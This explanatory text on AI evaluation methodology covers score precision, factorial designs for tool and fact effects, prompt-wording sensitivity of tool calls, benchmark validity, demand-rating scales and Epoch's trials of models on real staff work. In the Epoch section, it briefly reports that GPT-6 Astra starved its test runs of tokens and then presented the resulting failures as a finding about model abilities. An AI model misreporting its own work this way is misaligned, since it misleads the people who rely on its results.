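Small score differences can come from chance even when a benchmark freezes its pages. In *CAFE* (2026), a small model scored 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus after training with a new method and 6.8% after training with a rival one. On 830 questions, that is a difference of seven or eight correct answers, about what chance alone could produce.

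### How precise is a score?

The *standard error* estimates how far a score would typically be from its long-run value because of chance. For *n* independent items, one run each, and an average score of *p*, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score near 50% on 50 items has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on each side, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true score from 36% to 64%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

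Running the same items again helps less than adding new ones, because a score varies for two reasons. The benchmark's makers could have chosen other items, and the model could have answered the same items differently. With *r* runs per item, and pᵢ as the model's chance of success on item *i*, the two parts are

SE² = (variance of pᵢ between items)/n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(nr)

Only the second part shrinks with more runs. The two imaginary models show the extremes. On 50 items, the model with even odds on every item has a standard error of 7 points after one run and 1.6 points after 20. The model that is always right on half the items still has a standard error of 7 points after 20 runs, because every rerun gives the same results.

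Real models fall in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 scored 46.3% over more than 10,000 runs, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points on either side. Running each of the 507 tasks once would have given a margin of about 4.3 points. By the formula above, even unlimited reruns would leave a margin of about 3.1 points, so narrowing it much further would require new tasks.

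An estimate of how well a model handles business tasks in general has to account for variation from the choice of tasks. If the question is only whether an update improved the results on these 507 tasks, only variation between reruns matters, and more runs help a great deal. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares settings this way, by testing whether the number of successes on each task tends to rise. This can detect an improvement from one success to two even if the agent still doesn't succeed every time.

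A score is also less precise than the number of test items suggests when the items are related. The 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam belong to only 136 families, so its confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, as Rojas notes. The standard error for Astra's 92.4% is about 2 points.

Repeating runs also doesn't correct for a constant disadvantage, such as a missing calculator or too little memory. Other disadvantages last only a few hours. Anthropic has noticed that scores seem to vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, although it hasn't measured the effect. Twenty runs in one afternoon would all share that condition, so Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several times and days.

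## How to tell which feature produced a score

To find out whether a tool, a missing fact or another feature is responsible for a score, an evaluator has to change that feature while holding the others constant. If two features might affect each other, the evaluator needs to test every combination of the two. Repeating the same test makes the score more precise but doesn't show which feature produced it.

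### A worked example

Suppose a model does badly on 200 questions, each of which requires a few facts and a calculation. An evaluator runs all 200 under four conditions, with or without a code interpreter and with or without the necessary facts in the prompt. These results are invented:

| | Facts withheld | Facts supplied | Effect of supplying facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 60 correct (30%) | 110 correct (55%) | +25 points |
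| Code | 70 correct (35%) | 170 correct (85%) | +50 points |
| Effect of code | +5 points | +30 points | |

The *main effect* of a feature is its average effect across the settings of the other feature. The *interaction* is the amount by which one feature's effect depends on the other:

- Main effect of code: (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points
- Main effect of facts: (25 + 50)/2 = 37.5 points
- Interaction: 30 − 5 = 25 points

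The main effect of code is a poor summary here, because code adds either 5 points or 30 and never 17.5.

Code alone adds 5 points to the score, facts alone add 25, and the two together add 55. The remaining 25 points appear only when the model has both, so there is no correct way to divide them between code and facts. If the evaluator had changed both features at once, they could easily have credited code with all 55 points.

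The comparison is even more misleading if each team provides a feature that the other leaves out. One team might supply the facts without code and report 55%, while the other allows code without the facts and reports 35%. Code would then seem to lower the score by 20 points, although it raises the score whether or not the model has the facts.

Testing one feature at a time isn't enough either. Adding each feature separately to the bare set-up, the evaluator would find gains of 5 and 25 points and expect a score of 60% with both. Removing each feature separately from the full set-up would give losses of 30 and 50 points, which add up to 80 points, more than the total gain of 55.

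Some interaction is normal because the chances multiply, as in the lighthouse example. If code and facts each multiplied the score by the same factor in every condition, the score with both would be 30% × (35/30) × (55/30), or 64%. That doesn't fully explain the actual score of 85%. Perhaps the model already knows the facts mainly for questions with easy calculations, where code helps little. The evaluator could check whether the questions the model can answer from memory have easier calculations than the others.

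### Keeping everything else the same

The evaluator should use the same questions in every condition and compare the results question by question. Without the facts, code raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 70. Suppose it corrected 14 answers and spoiled 4. If *b* is the number corrected, *c* the number spoiled and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

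The standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain runs from about 1 to 9 points. With a different set of 200 questions in each condition, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 14. Pairing helps because it removes the chance that one set of questions was easier. It helps much less if the questions solved with code differ a lot from those solved without it. If code had corrected 45 answers and spoiled 35, the standard error would have been 4.5 points.

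Several other parts of the set-up can change by accident when the evaluator adds code:

- *The tool set.* A code interpreter with internet access can download the missing facts, so the evaluator would no longer be withholding them.
- *The budget.* If the model gets more tokens or time along with the code interpreter, the larger budget may produce some of the gain.
- *The answer format.* *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (October 2026) compared two ways of reading a multiple-choice answer. On questions about networks, the model Phi-4 scored 71% when the researchers took the option letter it rated most probable as its first token, and 80% when they read the letter after a line marked "ANSWER:".

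Supplying facts also makes the prompt longer. The evaluator could control for this by adding irrelevant facts of the same length to the other prompts, although these might distract the model.

### When the wording decides whether a model uses its tool

A model with access to a tool may use it under one wording of a question but not another. The main experiment in *Prompt Sensitivity* tested this with six open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using five wordings in each of five subjects. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called an atom-counting tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms without the tool and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the tool's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

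To measure how much wording affects a comparison between two models, the researchers calculated the gap between the models' scores under each wording and subtracted the smallest gap from the largest. If model A leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, this *wording spread* is 17 points. The median spread for molecules was also 17 points when the models had tools, but only 2 points when the prompt supplied the tools' results.

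The table compares tool use with reasoning in text. Each comparison in the last column is between two models given the data in the same format, such as a particular chemical notation.

| Subject | What the tools return | Change in accuracy with tools | Comparisons with a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | The answer | +18 to +48 points | 37 of 60 |
| Networks | The answer | +2 to +8 points | 12 of 45 |
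| Music notation | Some of the answers | +9 to +16 points | 17 of 45 |
| Financial tables | Values to combine | −33 to −4 points | 15 of 45 |
| Mathematics | Values to combine | −26 to +1 points | 5 of 15 |

Tools raised accuracy where a program could answer the question directly, but they also made many comparisons depend more on wording. Only two comparisons, both on molecules, became less dependent on it. With tools, one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another in 4 of the 15 pairs of models in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. Without tools, this did not happen in any pair.

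The cause is clearest for molecules. If a model calls a tool on a share *c* of questions, its accuracy is

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is its accuracy on the questions where it calls a tool and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. For molecules, a₁ was 97% to 100% under every wording, so the score depended mostly on how often the model called. Qwen3-8B's call rate varied by 43 percentage points between wordings.

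Letting the models call tools in their built-in format, instead of writing calls as plain text, removed the detected effect for molecules, and so did describing the tools differently. Each change was tested on three models and made them call tools on nearly every question. Before each change, 10 of 12 comparisons had a wider spread than when the models answered without tools, and afterwards none did. Quadrupling the token budget didn't help, and a third description of the tools left 9 of 12 comparisons with a wider spread.

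Making half the tools' results wrong also removed the effect, but only because calling a tool no longer helped much. The models' call rates still varied as much as before. Evaluators therefore shouldn't judge a set-up by its stability alone.

The built-in format worked less well elsewhere. It reduced the number of wider comparisons from 4 to 1 out of 9 for networks, and from 6 to 4 out of 9 for financial tables. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's call rate with this format still ranged from 24% to 84%. For tables and mathematics, the call rate explained little of the variation in the original plain-text set-up. When the researchers replaced the tools with dummies that returned no information, four models kept calling the dummies until they ran out of calls, in 17% to 68% of the runs on tables.

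The study leaves uncertain how far this applies to the leading models, since it covered only open models and used five wordings for most tests. Larger models in the Qwen3 family called the tools under almost every wording, but an older 72-billion-parameter model had the most variable call rate. Choosing the best model from a single wording and then using it with the others lost an average of only 3 points in music and less than 1 point in the other subjects.

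### Does the benchmark measure the right ability?

An experiment can correctly identify what raised a score even if the benchmark is a poor measure of the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

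These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often had to make judgment calls, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a paper at one of those conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the demands a test makes that it isn't meant to assess. If a reasoning test requires background knowledge, evaluators should test whether the model has that knowledge and then adjust the score. If it requires a strict answer format, they should separately test whether the model can follow the format and allow retries.

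Sometimes a benchmark's makers can remove the unwanted demand. The makers of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't hide its reasoning, but other evaluators may not do the same. Bean and colleagues suggest asking for a mathematical expression and having the grader calculate its value. For the snowball problem described earlier, the model would write 60/(20 − 8), and the grader would calculate that Jay needs five hours. Models with and without a calculator would then face the same test.

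### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales and uses them to rate individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. The time scale accounts for the way errors build up when one question contains many easy steps.

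GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). The ratings showed that some benchmarks test more than their makers intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made substantial demands on most other scales.

Zhou and colleagues then estimated each model's ability on each scale:

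1. Group the questions by how much they demand on that scale.
2. Leave out any question that demands more on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason.
3. Fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level.
4. Take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability.

Llama 3.1 405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Adding many more copies of the hardest ones would bring the percentage below 40% without changing the ability estimate.

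One can predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities. If a question needs level 4 knowledge of chemistry and the model's ability in that area is 2, the model will probably fail, however well it reasons. To predict more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

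They measured how often these predictions favored a question the language model got right over one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the question's text, with a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

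The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, but predictions there were weaker for models trained to reason at length. The figure for OpenAI's o1 was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues also say their method gives causal explanations, which is a stronger claim than saying it predicts well. The ratings for different demands often rise together, so a question that needs a lot of knowledge may also need difficult reasoning. If a model fails such a question, the ratings alone can't show which demand caused the failure. A direct test would be to give the model the facts and ask the question again.

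The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* presents it as settling the debate over whether AI can reason, because tests with conflicting results require different levels of the same abilities. That probably explains some of the conflicts, but in the Tower of Hanoi dispute the results also depended on whether the models could run code. The scales don't cover tool use. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a 2026 follow-up, the tests were still text-only, with no external tools or agent tasks. They also had no questions rated above level 5, which makes estimates for the strongest models less reliable.

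### From benchmarks to real work

High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

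An earlier round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result against a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results from an employee. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean that they are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

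Unlike typical benchmark items, these tasks require the model to gather the context itself, infer what is wanted from examples, and make judgments that no answer key can check. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, it included too much information.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that evaluators also make.

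Despite this result, models can do some of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will make models look less useful than they are. Eleven tasks from one research organization are also a narrow sample of work.

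The trial also does not show which difference from benchmarks caused the failures. Epoch could test this using the design in the worked example, giving models the background an employee would have in some runs and clearer instructions in others. If the background alone raised scores to the employee standard, the failures would be due to missing context rather than poor judgment.

A single index can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167.

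Controlled comparisons are possible on realistic work. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. With enough participants, random assignment makes it unlikely that one model went to much better programmers. But with only one task, the pilot can't show whether the speed-up would be similar on other work.

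### What to report with a score

For readers to interpret a score, its report should state:

- **The model:** the exact version, the reasoning effort and the temperature.
- **The questions:** how many there were, how the evaluators chose them, whether they removed any, and how they checked for contamination.
- **The prompt:** its full text, including any facts or worked examples, and the results under other wordings if the evaluators tried them.
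- **The tools:** what the model could use, whether it had internet access, the format for calls, and how often it made them.
- **The scaffold and limits:** the software version, the limits on tokens, steps, time and memory, how many runs reached a limit, and how the grader counted those runs.
- **The grading:** the required answer format, who or what graded the answers, and whether partial answers earned credit.
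- **The calculation:** the number of runs per question, the measure used (with *k* for pass@k or pass^k), and the margin of error.
- **The claim:** the ability that the score is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does.

*Prompt Sensitivity* also recommends running the test with the tools' results already in the prompt. If a model does well that way but poorly when it has to call the tools, it has trouble getting the information rather than using it.

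Most of the details can go in an appendix, but the main conditions should appear next to the score. For the best result in the worked example, the summary might read: "The model answered 85% of 200 questions correctly in one run (95% confidence interval 80% to 90%). The prompt supplied the necessary facts, and the model had a Python interpreter without internet access. It ran code on 92% of the questions, and 1% of the runs reached the 20,000-token limit."
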